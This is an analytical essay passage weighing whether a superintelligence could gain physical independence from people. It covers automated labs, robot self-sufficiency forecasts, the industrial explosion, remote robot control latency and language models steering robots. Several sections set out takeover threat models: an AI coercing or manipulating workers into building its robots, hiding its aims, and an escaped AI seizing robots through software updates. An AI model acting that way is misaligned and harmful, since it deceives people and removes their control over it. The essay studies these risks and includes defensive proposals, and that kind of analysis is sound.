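Mathematics needs almost no physical experiments. A program called a proof checker can confirm every step of a proof written in a formal language, so nobody has to trust whoever or whatever produced it. Mathematicians still have to read a proof written in ordinary prose. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei said that AI models were beginning to make progress on unsolved problems, and they have made considerably more since. A formal proof that outsiders can check themselves is much stronger evidence of such a result than a company's announcement, provided that the formal statement matches the intended problem.

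Software is similar, because a computer can run a program and test it within seconds. Amodei cites an assessment by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could do, with 50% reliability, tasks that take people about four hours. Newer models do better. But tests on a computer cover only what their writers thought of, and a program that controls a crane still has to work with a real crane in the wind.

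The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* groups physics with mathematics as a field where computation alone can verify ideas. This holds for some calculations, but Amodei's particle physicists can check whether a theory is consistent but not whether it is true.

Some people expect AI research to speed up first because it takes place largely on computers. The usual objection is that AI needs data from the world. *Limits to Learning* argues that data fundamentally limits intelligence. Forethought, a research organisation, examined possible data bottlenecks and was not convinced that any would stop AI progress from accelerating. One possible bottleneck was that AI systems would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect.

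An earlier forecast gives some reason to be cautious about predictions of such bottlenecks. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* reported an estimate that language models would use up the supply of high-quality text around 2026 if they kept growing at recent rates. AI kept improving that year, whether or not the text ran out. But even if Forethought's conclusion is correct, it only makes fast thinking more likely and does not determine *n*.

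### Where prediction rests on old measurements

The scenario that Kelly rejects begins with a superintelligence solving protein folding, the problem of working out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which is not a superintelligence, largely solved the prediction part of this problem in 2020. Scientists can now get a predicted shape in minutes, where measuring one might have taken months or years. Amodei treats AlphaFold as a proof of principle because it did much better than decades of careful physics-based modelling.

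AlphaFold shows that computation can replace many experiments, but DeepMind trained it on roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. In Yudkowsky's story, people solve the senders' equivalent of protein folding largely by thinking about the senders' physics. In reality, attempts to work from physics fell behind methods that learned from data. A superintelligence might make the physics approach work. So far, though, the success has come from software that learned from past experiments, and it would be hard to repeat in a field without such data.

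Researchers also can't fully predict from a protein's predicted shape how it will behave among thousands of others, so drug developers still run trials. AlphaFold did not lead to a new manufacturing technology within days. This doesn't refute the scenario, which assumes a far more capable system, but predicting shapes was evidently not the only obstacle.

### Laboratories that a model can run

In automated laboratories, a model can choose experiments and machines can carry them out. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) lists several, including a free-roaming robot that did a chemist's tasks and CAMEO, a system that searches for new materials. CAMEO uses active learning, which means it chooses each experiment based on how informative the result is likely to be. The crew used a simple form of this method when it tested the midpoint of the cable.

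OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a Ginkgo cloud laboratory, where robots run experiments submitted through software. They wanted to lower the cost of a common method for making proteins without living cells. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost*, the system tested more than 36,000 different reactions in six rounds. The project's preprint, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, reports a 40% lower cost per gram of protein than the best previous result and a 27% higher yield.

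GPT-5 analysed the data, formed hypotheses and designed the next round, while the machines handled liquids and took measurements. R&D World reports that the work took six months with "minimal human intervention". But people had chosen the goal, built the laboratory and developed the earlier methods that the system improved on. Buntz (2026) stresses in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that AI did not produce all of the gains.

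This project relied much more on running experiments in parallel than on avoiding them. Each round averaged about 6,000 reactions. If the laboratory had run all 36,000 one after another at an hour each, they would have taken more than four years. The six rounds took six months, and GPT-5 presumably needed only a small part of that time for thinking. A model that thought 1,000 times faster would therefore probably not have finished much sooner, unless it also needed fewer rounds.

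The results don't show how many experiments GPT-5's thinking saved, because they include no comparison with a weaker model or a human team working on the same problem with the same machines. That comparison would be more useful for judging premise 3 than another record for low cost. Researchers could give one problem to several models of different ability and count the rounds each needed to reach the same result. If the number kept falling as the models improved, that would support Yudkowsky's side of the argument, at least in that field, while a levelling off would support Kelly's.

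The protein project also suited automation unusually well, because each reaction was small and the machines could measure its result directly. Bridge engineers can't build 6,000 trial piers in one river to see which stand, so they test small models and calculate the rest from what they have learned from earlier bridges.

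## Whether robots could replace the people that AI depends on

The computers that run an AI need people to keep them working. People get fuel to the power stations, clear faults on the power lines, replace failed chips and cooling pumps, and run the mines and factories that supply the parts. If all these people died, most data centres would probably lose power within days or weeks, however intelligent the programs in them were.

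Premise 4, that a superintelligence needs many bodies of its own, is therefore most plausible if its goal is to survive without people. It would then need machines for every job its human workers did, unless it had invented a new manufacturing technology to use instead of robots.

### What self-sufficiency would take

In January 2026, Cotra defined a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The definition covers the AI systems, their chips, the industries that make and power those chips, and the robots that build and maintain those industries. The robots have to be in place already, because if people were still running the power stations when everyone died, an AI that knew how to do the job might not get robots there in time.

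The AIs would first have to keep the power on, which means repairing and eventually replacing power lines, generators and buildings. Then they would have to make more copies of themselves. More efficient software would let them fit extra copies onto existing chips for a while, but eventually they would need more chips. That means mining high-purity quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers, and building new data centres and power stations. To keep growing, they would also need new sources of energy and materials as the old ones ran out, and some protection against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would take them well beyond present human science.

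This is a demanding standard because AIs that could keep today's data centres running for 50 years but could not expand would fail it, even though they would have outlived everyone.

In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines can just barely keep a sector producing without people. Farming is far from that point. Tractors and harvesters have multiplied what a farmer can grow, but without farmers, output would fall to zero. Machines can therefore do 99% of the work in an industry and still be unable to run it alone, so the share of work that robots do is a poor guide to how close AI is to self-sufficiency.

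In her debate with Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems. She did not calculate the figure and would like someone to map the whole production chain and track how many people it needs each year.

### Control before self-sufficiency

Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on people for important physical tasks. They might then manipulate or coerce people into building the equipment that would make the AI systems self-sufficient. In that case, a shortage of robots would not have stopped the systems from gaining power, and they would have used that power to get robots.

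In 2025, the research organisation RAND studied whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They looked at nuclear war, biological pathogens and climate change, and concluded that it would be very hard, but not impossible, for an AI to cause extinction.

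The team found that an AI could cause human extinction only if it adopted extinction as an objective, gained control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuaded people to help it and hid what it was doing, and could carry on without human support.

The last condition resembles Cotra's self-sufficiency but is weaker. Vermeer includes it because the AI would still have more to do after society began to collapse, so it would have to keep running until it finished. Stockpiled fuel and spare parts might be enough for that, whereas Cotra's AIs would have to keep replacing their fuel and parts indefinitely.

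Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI that had already taken control could spend decades having people build the robots that would replace them. This is a good answer if people could not regain control. But the AI would depend throughout that time on workers who could stop working, and they would have a strong reason to stop if they learned that the robots were meant to replace them.

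### Two forecasts

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within 10, by early 2036. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's scepticism comes from his reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where the company Starship was using small wheeled robots to deliver lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. The hardware needed no breakthrough, and Lee can't say exactly what has held the robots back. He suspects a combination of thin profit margins, the human labour needed for maintenance, and the engineering needed to make the robots more reliable and easier to repair.

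Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, suggested that automating a factory owned by TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, would be far more profitable than automating lunch, which has thin margins. Lee asked whether the factory would run much faster without its staff, and if not, where the large profit would come from. Collier replied that the United States has too few trained workers for the chip factories it wants to build. Cotra answered that AI companies want more chips than TSMC can supply, so the profit would come from building more factories. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but he wasn't sure that robots could do any of the missing workers' jobs.

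### Bad bodies or bad brains

Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots are not very useful. Cotra leans towards blaming their brains rather than their bodies. The difference matters a lot because a company can send better software to every robot it has sold, but it has to build better bodies one at a time.

If a skilled person can do a job by operating a machine remotely, the machine's body is good enough for that job, and automating it requires only a better controller. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have since built underwater structures and performed surgery in similar ways. These examples support Cotra's view for those jobs. But in each case somebody was willing to pay for special equipment because a person could not be there, so the examples don't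 show that an affordable robot could do ordinary maintenance.

Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking up an object without crushing it requires the right force, and human hands are full of touch sensors that help people judge that force. Rodney Brooks has made a more fundamental criticism. As Collier summarises it, engineers don't have sensors that can record the signals people use in skilled handwork, so they have no data for teaching it to robots.

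Collier also reports the reply that robots may not need the human sense of touch. Self-driving cars have cameras that are worse than eyes, but they make up for this with radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. A robot hand might likewise combine pressure sensors with infrared. Binder replies that amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. This is good evidence that a lot of work doesn't require a human hand, but weaker evidence about robots, because the wearer can feel the pull of the cable and usually has another hand.

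Lee himself suggests that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. That might be easier than copying the human hand, but people would have to rebuild a very large number of machines.

### Wear and repair

Lee also questions how long robot bodies last. He compares a million-dollar prototype, which runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repair after a few days, with a human body, which can work for decades and heals when cut.

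Binder's figures show how much durability affects a robot's cost. He supposes that a $30,000 robot, working around the clock, replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour. It would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. But if it wore out beyond repair after one week, it would cost about $179 an hour. If it could be repaired each week instead, each repair would have to cost less than $5,040, the value of a week's work, to leave anything towards the robot's price.

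If robots had to work without people, money would no longer matter, but the robots would have to repair one another faster than they broke down. Suppose each robot breaks down after 168 hours of work and another robot needs 24 hours to repair it. The fleet would then spend one-seventh of its working time on repairs. If a repair took 168 hours, the robots would do nothing else. Making the spare parts would take still more time.

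### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories because the workers' unwritten knowledge would be gone. AIs that had lost all their human colleagues would be in a similar position.

Cotra answers that companies will already have trained AI systems on this knowledge, because automating the work is profitable. Cotra also argues that the AIs may be intelligent enough to relearn it by reading and by trying things, even if they do them badly at first. Relearning could be slow, however, because thinking can't fully replace experiments. If relearning chip-making took 10 years, the AIs would survive only if their existing chips and power supply lasted that long.

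Toyota is trying something close to Cotra's first answer. According to Ekonomim's *Dünya devinin fabrikalarında 400 bin robot insanlarla birlikte çalışacak*, workers on some production lines wear attachments shaped like the fingers of a robot called ELEY and repeat a task until the robot can copy it. ELEY moves on wheels and has two-fingered grippers. In one test, it folded a T-shirt 1,500 times in two weeks, and could then do it almost without error. Two fingers were evidently enough for soft cloth, but the robot needed far more practice than most people, who learn to fold a T-shirt in a few attempts. The method also captures what a worker's hands do, but may not capture why an experienced worker would change a setting before a machine failed.

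La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026), citing Reuters, says that most of the 400,000 robots Toyota plans to install would be conventional industrial machines and that Toyota has not yet approved a budget. Ekonomim reports that all 400,000 would be humanoid, which seems to be a misunderstanding. That would be more than 10 times the number of humanoid robots that all manufacturers shipped in the first nine months of 2026.

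The plan fits Lee's expectation that companies will mostly buy specialised machines, which are cheaper and easier to repair, and pay people to do the remaining 1 to 5% of the job. He thinks humanoid robots are the development to watch, because a robot that could take a person's place might eventually do that remainder too. Cotra expects physical work to follow the same path as mental work, where programs for single tasks such as chess came before much more general ones. For premise 4, a specialised machine such as an excavator controlled by a program counts as a body just as a robot with legs does, but the excavator can't replace its own hydraulic hose.

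### Humanoid robots in late 2026

Manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Counterpoint Research figures in IT Home's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Estimates for all of 2025 range from about 13,000 (Gizmochina's *Chinese robot company AGIBOT took 39% of the global humanoid market*, 2026) to about 18,000 (CGTN, 2026). Even by the higher estimate, manufacturers shipped more than twice as many robots in the first nine months of 2026 as in all of 2025.

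Few of these robots do the kind of work that keeps a power station running. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that manufacturers shipped about 22,000 in the first half of the year. More than 60% were for entertainment, research or producing data, which includes recording movements to train other robots. Another 19% served or guided visitors. Only 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics, about 4,000 robots in total.

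TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives figures for the same six months that look more impressive, with 19,100 shipments and industrial and commercial uses at more than 70%. The two counts probably differ mainly in their categories, since a robot that performs at a shopping centre could count as "commercial" in one and "entertainment" in the other.

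Some robots already do routine work. IT Home reports that the Chinese company Galbot has moved its pharmacy robots from a trial to daily operation, and that AgiBot, the largest manufacturer, expects to have about 1,000 robots in one chain of theme parks by the end of the year. But Counterpoint's Ethan Qi said the use of humanoids in factories and warehouses was still at the proof-of-concept stage, and he expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

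That is slower than Counterpoint Research once expected. Its *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* predicted that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would account for 72% of installations in 2027. Their share was about 18% in early 2026, so it would have to rise about fourfold by 2027. The report also predicted that total installations would pass 100,000 by 2027, which looks achievable. So far, companies have found it easier to build humanoid robots than to find factory work for them.

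Good evidence on failure rates is scarce. AgiBot claims a 100% success rate for robots that separate acceptable products from faulty ones, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). The first workstation took about four months to set up, and later copies took one to two weeks. These are the company's own figures for one task. They support the idea that a robot's skill is quick to copy once it exists, but they don't include how many hours the robots run between breakdowns, which Lee would need to know.

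### From thousands of robots to a billion

Cotra asked Lee whether it would be right to extrapolate if everyone agreed that robot bodies were as good as human ones and production was doubling every year. For example, if factories made 10,000 such robots in the first year and output kept doubling annually, they would be making 100 million a year after about 13 more years (log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3) and a billion a year after about 17 (log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6).

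Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 robot shipments in 2026, which would be a higher starting point. Growth might also be slower. Omdia, which estimated 13,000 shipments for 2025, forecasts nearly 2.6 million a year by 2035, or about 70% growth a year. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts growth of nearly 95% a year up to 2030, close to doubling each year.

| First year's output | Annual growth | Years to 100 million a year | Years to 1 billion a year |
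|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100% | 13.3 | 16.6 |
| 50,000 | 100% | 11.0 | 14.3 |
| 50,000 | 70% | 14.3 | 18.7 |

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots, which is about what the table shows. He and Cotra therefore mostly agree on how fast production could grow, but they disagree on whether that growth has started, because Lee does not accept that today's humanoids are the working prototype.

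If robot production doubled every year from 50,000 in 2026, factories would have built about 51 million robots by the end of 2035, just before the date in Cotra's forecast. At 70% annual growth, they would have built about 14 million. Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI, so these totals would not obviously rule out her forecast if each robot could do a person's job.

The number of working robots also depends on how long each one lasts. If production doubled every year, robots that never wore out would total only about twice the latest year's output, and robots that lasted a year would about equal that output. A lifetime of 30 years is therefore not much better than one of a year or two during rapid growth. A lifetime of one week would be disastrous, because factories making 100 million robots a year would keep fewer than 2 million in service.

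### The industrial explosion

Production of a new machine seldom doubles every year for long. Eventually buyers have enough of it, or the industry runs short of workers, materials or money. Some researchers think robots would be different because they could build more robots themselves. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought called the resulting growth an "industrial explosion" in 2025, and Binder has tried to calculate how fast it could be.

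Binder assumes that AI can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost and can therefore operate robots. He assumes no superintelligence and no new technology. He uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what every industry buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. The 2017 tables cover 402 industries. Binder replaces the workers with robots and chips and calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself. Physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years if he allows for construction time.

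Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless without workers to staff them, but if robots could staff them, much more investment would be profitable. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvested half its output would still double every 20 months.

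He does not expect this at first. Starting from today's economy, total production would take several years to double, because robots and the tools for making them are scarce. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

Economists have a historical reason to doubt that growth will speed up, as Cotra explains in an interview with Wiblin. The richest economies have grown at about 2% a year for 100 to 150 years, and neither electricity nor computers changed that. Those who expect faster growth answer that 2% is already very fast compared with 3000 BC, when growth was perhaps 0.1%. They add that AIs and robots that did everything needed to make more AIs and robots would face different limits. The 2% record does come entirely from economies that needed human workers, but that also means no economy has ever grown in the way Binder describes, so his calculation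 has no precedent.

Another objection is that some tasks may resist automation. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people, because those whose jobs had been automated could move to the remaining tasks. This assumes that there are people available and that they would move to wherever the work was, such as Lee's mine in Chile. If an AI population were trying to survive alone, a single essential task that no machine could do might stop production. An economy could therefore go through an industrial explosion without reaching Cotra's adequacy.

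Running out of minerals seems a smaller problem. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost wouldn't slow growth much. Oil would run short, and Binder estimates that an economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would double roughly every two years. He thinks governments could slow the process but would find it hard to stop it, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than those that didn't.

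A more basic limitation is that the tables don't show what a chip factory's workers knew. They show what the factory pays for electricity and equipment, and the calculation can substitute robots for its wage bill. Binder deals with the missing knowledge by assuming AI that can do whatever a skilled employee can, which Lee doubts will come soon.

### Taking over robots that people built

Premise 4 refers to a superintelligence's own bodies, but the system might not have to build them. A second RAND paper, *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), warns that millions of robots, including self-driving cars, drones and household machines, could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile state or an AI that had escaped control. If Binder is right about the profits, companies would build most of a superintelligence's future workforce on their own initiative.

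Vermeer and colleagues worry most about robots that combine mobility, skilled hands and enough on-board computing to run a very capable model. They consider general-purpose robots riskier than specialised ones, because someone who takes over a specialised robot, such as a vacuum cleaner, gains only its narrow abilities. But the robots that could do the last 1% of a person's job would have to be general-purpose. They recommend giving each robot only the abilities its work requires. One rule they suggest would allow software updates only while a robot is at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station. They accept that the benefits of robots probably outweigh the risks in most settings, and that there is no agreement on when sufficiently capable AI will exist.

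Seized robots could do great damage without being able to keep an AI running. A thousand robots working as theme-park guides would lack the skills to repair a transformer, and they would stop when their batteries ran out unless someone kept the electricity on. An AI whose goal was to outlast people would gain far more from taking over robots already working in mines, power stations and chip factories, but very few humanoids worked in such places in late 2026.

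## How much intelligence each robot would have to carry

According to Premise 5, a superintelligence in a distant data centre could not control millions of robots, so each robot would need roughly human intelligence of its own. If the premise is wrong, most of the robots could be much simpler machines. Whether it is right depends largely on how quickly each decision has to be made.

### How far away the controller can be

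Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond. A signal has to reach the controller and come back, so if a robot needs a correction within 1 millisecond, the controller can be at most 100 km away. A round trip to the far side of the Earth, about 20,000 km away, takes about 200 milliseconds. Both figures assume a direct cable and leave no time for computing.

Dai, Xiang and Yang (2026) report in *6G Communication Networks Enabling Embodied Agents* that robot controllers often have to issue a command every millisecond, and that a robot may fall over if even 1% of its commands arrive 10 milliseconds late. A more intelligent controller could predict some of what will happen and send its commands early, but it couldn't predict every gust of wind or loose bolt. So a controller on or near the robot has to handle balance and grip.

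Real networks are much slower than light in fibre. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports its delays in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds to its American centres, where people advise the cars remotely, and 250 milliseconds to those in the Philippines. Light in fibre would cover the roughly 11,000 km from San Francisco to the Philippines in 55 milliseconds, so most of the delay must have other causes.

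*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers about eight metres in that time.

Planning can tolerate much longer delays. A radio signal takes about three to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so engineers on Earth send a rover instructions for a day or more at a time, and the rover finds its own way around rocks. Rovers can do this with far less than human intelligence because the rocks don't move and a rover that gets into trouble can usually stop and wait.

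### How much video a fleet would send

A remote planner would also need to see what its robots were doing. Suppose each robot has three cameras, each recording 640 × 480 pixels at 24 bits per pixel and 30 frames a second. Each camera then produces about 221 megabits a second. Suppose also that compression reduces this to 2 megabits a second, and that a robot doing routine work could instead send one 50-kilobyte picture from each camera every 10 seconds.

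| What each robot sends | Per robot | 1 million robots | 100 million robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed video | 664 Mbit/s | 664 Tbit/s | 66,400 Tbit/s |
| Compressed video | 6 Mbit/s | 6 Tbit/s | 600 Tbit/s |
| A picture per camera every 10 seconds | 0.12 Mbit/s | 0.12 Tbit/s | 12 Tbit/s |

Uncompressed video would be impractical even for a small fleet. *LA-IMR* (2025) used a laboratory rack of 32 robots, with two cameras each and a 10 Gbit/s network switch. At the resolution assumed here, their cameras would produce about 14 Gbit/s. Compressed video from a million robots is more manageable, since it is about as much data as a million households streaming films. But the robots would be uploading it, and mobile networks usually have less capacity for uploads than for downloads. A fleet of 100 million would probably have to send still images most of the time and send video only when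 something went wrong.

Computing power may be a tighter limit than bandwidth. *Advancing Multi-Robot Networks via MLLM-Driven Sensing, Communication, and Computation* (2026) describes two-armed robots whose controlling model is too large to run on board, so they send their camera images to a graphics processor in the cloud. The model processes a set of images 10 times a second and takes 70 to 80 milliseconds each time. One robot therefore keeps one processor busy most of the time, and a million robots might need nearly a million processors unless each could handle several robots' images together. Running the model in a data centre reduces the robot's weight and battery use, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the number of chips needed.

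In the same example, each cycle lasts 100 milliseconds. The model takes 70 to 80 milliseconds, and transferring the images locally adds at least 1.5 to 3. That leaves only about 17 to 28 milliseconds for the network round trip, so the data centre could be at most about 1,700 to 2,800 km away, and closer in practice.

### Slow planners and fast controllers

Robot makers deal with these limits by dividing the work between a large, slow model and a small, fast one. Many use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction in words and turns them into movements.

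Figure's *Helix* describes a two-part model for humanoid robots. The slow part has 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. It interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second. The fast part has 80 million parameters and sets the position of the upper body, including the fingers, 200 times a second. Both run on processors inside the robot. In one demonstration, two robots with identical copies of the model put away groceries together, following instructions such as handing a bag to the robot on the right.

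A later version adds a third part for balance and contact. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, this part has only 10 million parameters and issues commands 1,000 times a second. It receives the positions of the joints and the motion of the body, but no camera images. It is a local controller in the strict sense, since it does no planning and has no information about the robot's task. Figure says a robot with this system unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes without help. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that the company gave no error rates or number of attempts, and that the dishes were plastic.

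In *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind runs the large model in the cloud, where it responds in under 160 milliseconds, and a smaller program on the robot turns its output into movements. The resulting commands come about 250 milliseconds after the camera images they are based on. Because they arrive in batches, the robot can still make 50 movements a second.

A robot that waits for a fresh answer from a remote model moves slowly, but one that acts on an old answer may reach for something that is no longer there (*Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization*, 2026). *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) reduces the problem by storing upcoming commands on the robot's side, where a separate process sends them one at a time at a steady rate. This keeps the robot from freezing when the network or the large model is slow, though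 it can still carry out a bad command.

The newer models also separate planning from movement. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, which works out the steps of a task lasting several minutes while another model carries out the movements. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports tests in which the planner directed a simulated robot, a model controlling a real robot, and a person operating a robot remotely. Because the planner can work through any of the three, it does not need to be part of the body it directs.

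Octopuses evolved a similar arrangement. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, roughly two-thirds of them in its arms. In 2001, Germán Sumbre and colleagues cut the connection between an octopus's arm and its brain, then stimulated the arm's nerves electrically. The arm extended almost as it does in an intact animal. The brain can therefore start a movement and leave the details to the arm. In other experiments, octopuses used their eyes to guide an arm through a maze to food, so the brain can also direct an arm more closely.

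Octopus arms are evidence that a body part can contain a great many neurons and still do mostly a controller's work. Some writers treat the octopus as having nine minds, which would make it a good model for premise 5, but the arms are weaker evidence for that. An arm can extend on its own without having a plan, and nobody has shown that a severed arm can pursue a goal of its own.

### What happens when cars ask for advice

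A Waymo car carries much more than a local controller. It does all the real-time driving itself, including braking and choosing when to change lanes, so it counts as a sub-agent. When a situation is ambiguous, the car can ask a person, who replies within seconds on average, and it can reject the advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 advisers were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

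This suggests that a central planner could direct many bodies if each one seldom needed help. It is unclear how often self-driving cars need help, because all seven companies that Markey's office asked refused to say. Motional, one of the seven, did report that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026, because its cars had become better at getting round them.

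The arrangement failed in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut off power to about 30% of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights, but asked for confirmation so often that a backlog built up. According to San Francisco's transportation authority, the SFCTA, more than 1,500 cars stalled and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes.

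The delay came from having too few advisers and had little to do with distance. If 1,500 cars asked at once and each answer took 30 seconds, 70 people would need almost 11 minutes to answer every car once. Waymo's remedy was to give the cars more information about power cuts so that they could decide for themselves. A superintelligence could also have shortened the delay by running more copies of its planner, if it had spare computing power and the blackout had not cut the connections.

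Smarter cars would not have solved every problem that day. Stanford CIS, an Internet law centre at Stanford University, noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Somebody might have to free particular cars before others could move, which is hard if the system treats each car as independent. A controller that could see all the cars would have had an advantage here over 1,500 separate drivers, however intelligent.

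Remote advice also depends on the car detecting that it needs help, or on somebody watching it. In November 2026, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after three of them drove into a construction zone, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). Waymo said that its recent construction-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company later recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they had entered closed lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Remote advice can also be wrong. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car had passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote adviser.

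A car on a public road therefore needs some judgement about when to ask for help and when to doubt the answer. This takes more than a reflex but less than general human intelligence. Waymo claims its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers over 127 million miles in the same areas, so a machine can apparently drive very well on most days even if it can't cope with a construction site. Premise 5 leaves out such machines, which can plan within a narrow job but would be useless outside it.

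### How well language models steer robots

A superintelligence that put a general planner in each robot, or steered robots remotely with one, would need that planner to be good at physical tasks. Language models were poor at them in 2025. *Butter-Bench*, from Andon Labs (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), tested only the language model that plans a robot's actions, not the model that controls fine movement. The best models scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. The models struggled most with multi-step spatial planning and with understanding what people wanted. Models with extra training in physical reasoning did no better.

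Poor dexterity can't explain that result, because the test left out fine movement. The result is evidence against the view that a good text-trained planner needs only a better body. But the test used models from late 2025, and at least some robot skills have improved a lot since then.

In Anthropic's Project Fetch in August 2025, two teams of employees with no robotics expertise, one with Claude's help and one without, tried to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. The model of the time could not do the tasks alone. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, repeated most of the programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop and approved its commands. Over three trials, it took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds to finish the four tasks that both teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and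 361 minutes for the team without it.

Most of those tasks involved connecting to the robot's sensors and writing software, which language models are good at. The model still couldn't fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but with too little control. People using a hand controller had fetched the ball after some practice, by watching where it went and correcting the next push. Neither team had managed to write a program that could fetch it, although a researcher with more robotics experience later did.

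A roboticist would have been much faster than the volunteers, so the human comparison is less one-sided than it looks from the times. The more interesting result for premise 5 is that a model wrote working software for a robot it had not been specially trained to use. A central system that could write good controllers could send them to its robots to run. The intelligence needed to design a skill would then be in the data centre, and only the finished skill would be in the robot. So far, though, the model has failed to program ball control, which was the hardest part of fetching.

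### Arguments for a planner on the spot

In 1956, the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby described a general limit on control, which he called the law of requisite variety. If a system faces *D* different disturbances and has *R* possible responses, and any one response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance, then at least *D*/*R* different outcomes remain possible. For example, if the wind can push a girder in eight ways and the crane can make only two corrections, the girder can end up in at least four positions, at most one of which is correct. The crane needs at least eight corrections to put the girder in the correct position every time.

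Under the law, a central controller for a million robots would have to match the vast number of different disturbances they met at once, through a limited connection. That seems to favour putting intelligence in every robot, though the number of bits needed is smaller than it sounds. If each robot met one of eight disturbances every second, naming all the right responses would take 3 bits per robot, or 3 megabits a second for the whole fleet, which one home Internet connection could carry. It is harder to work out from the video which disturbance each robot has met, and to answer in time.

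Ashby's law also applies to the responses of the whole system, wherever they are. A controller in the robot's ankle that corrects for uneven ground adds to these responses without planning anything. The law therefore supports putting many responses near the disturbances, but they can be reflexes and skills.

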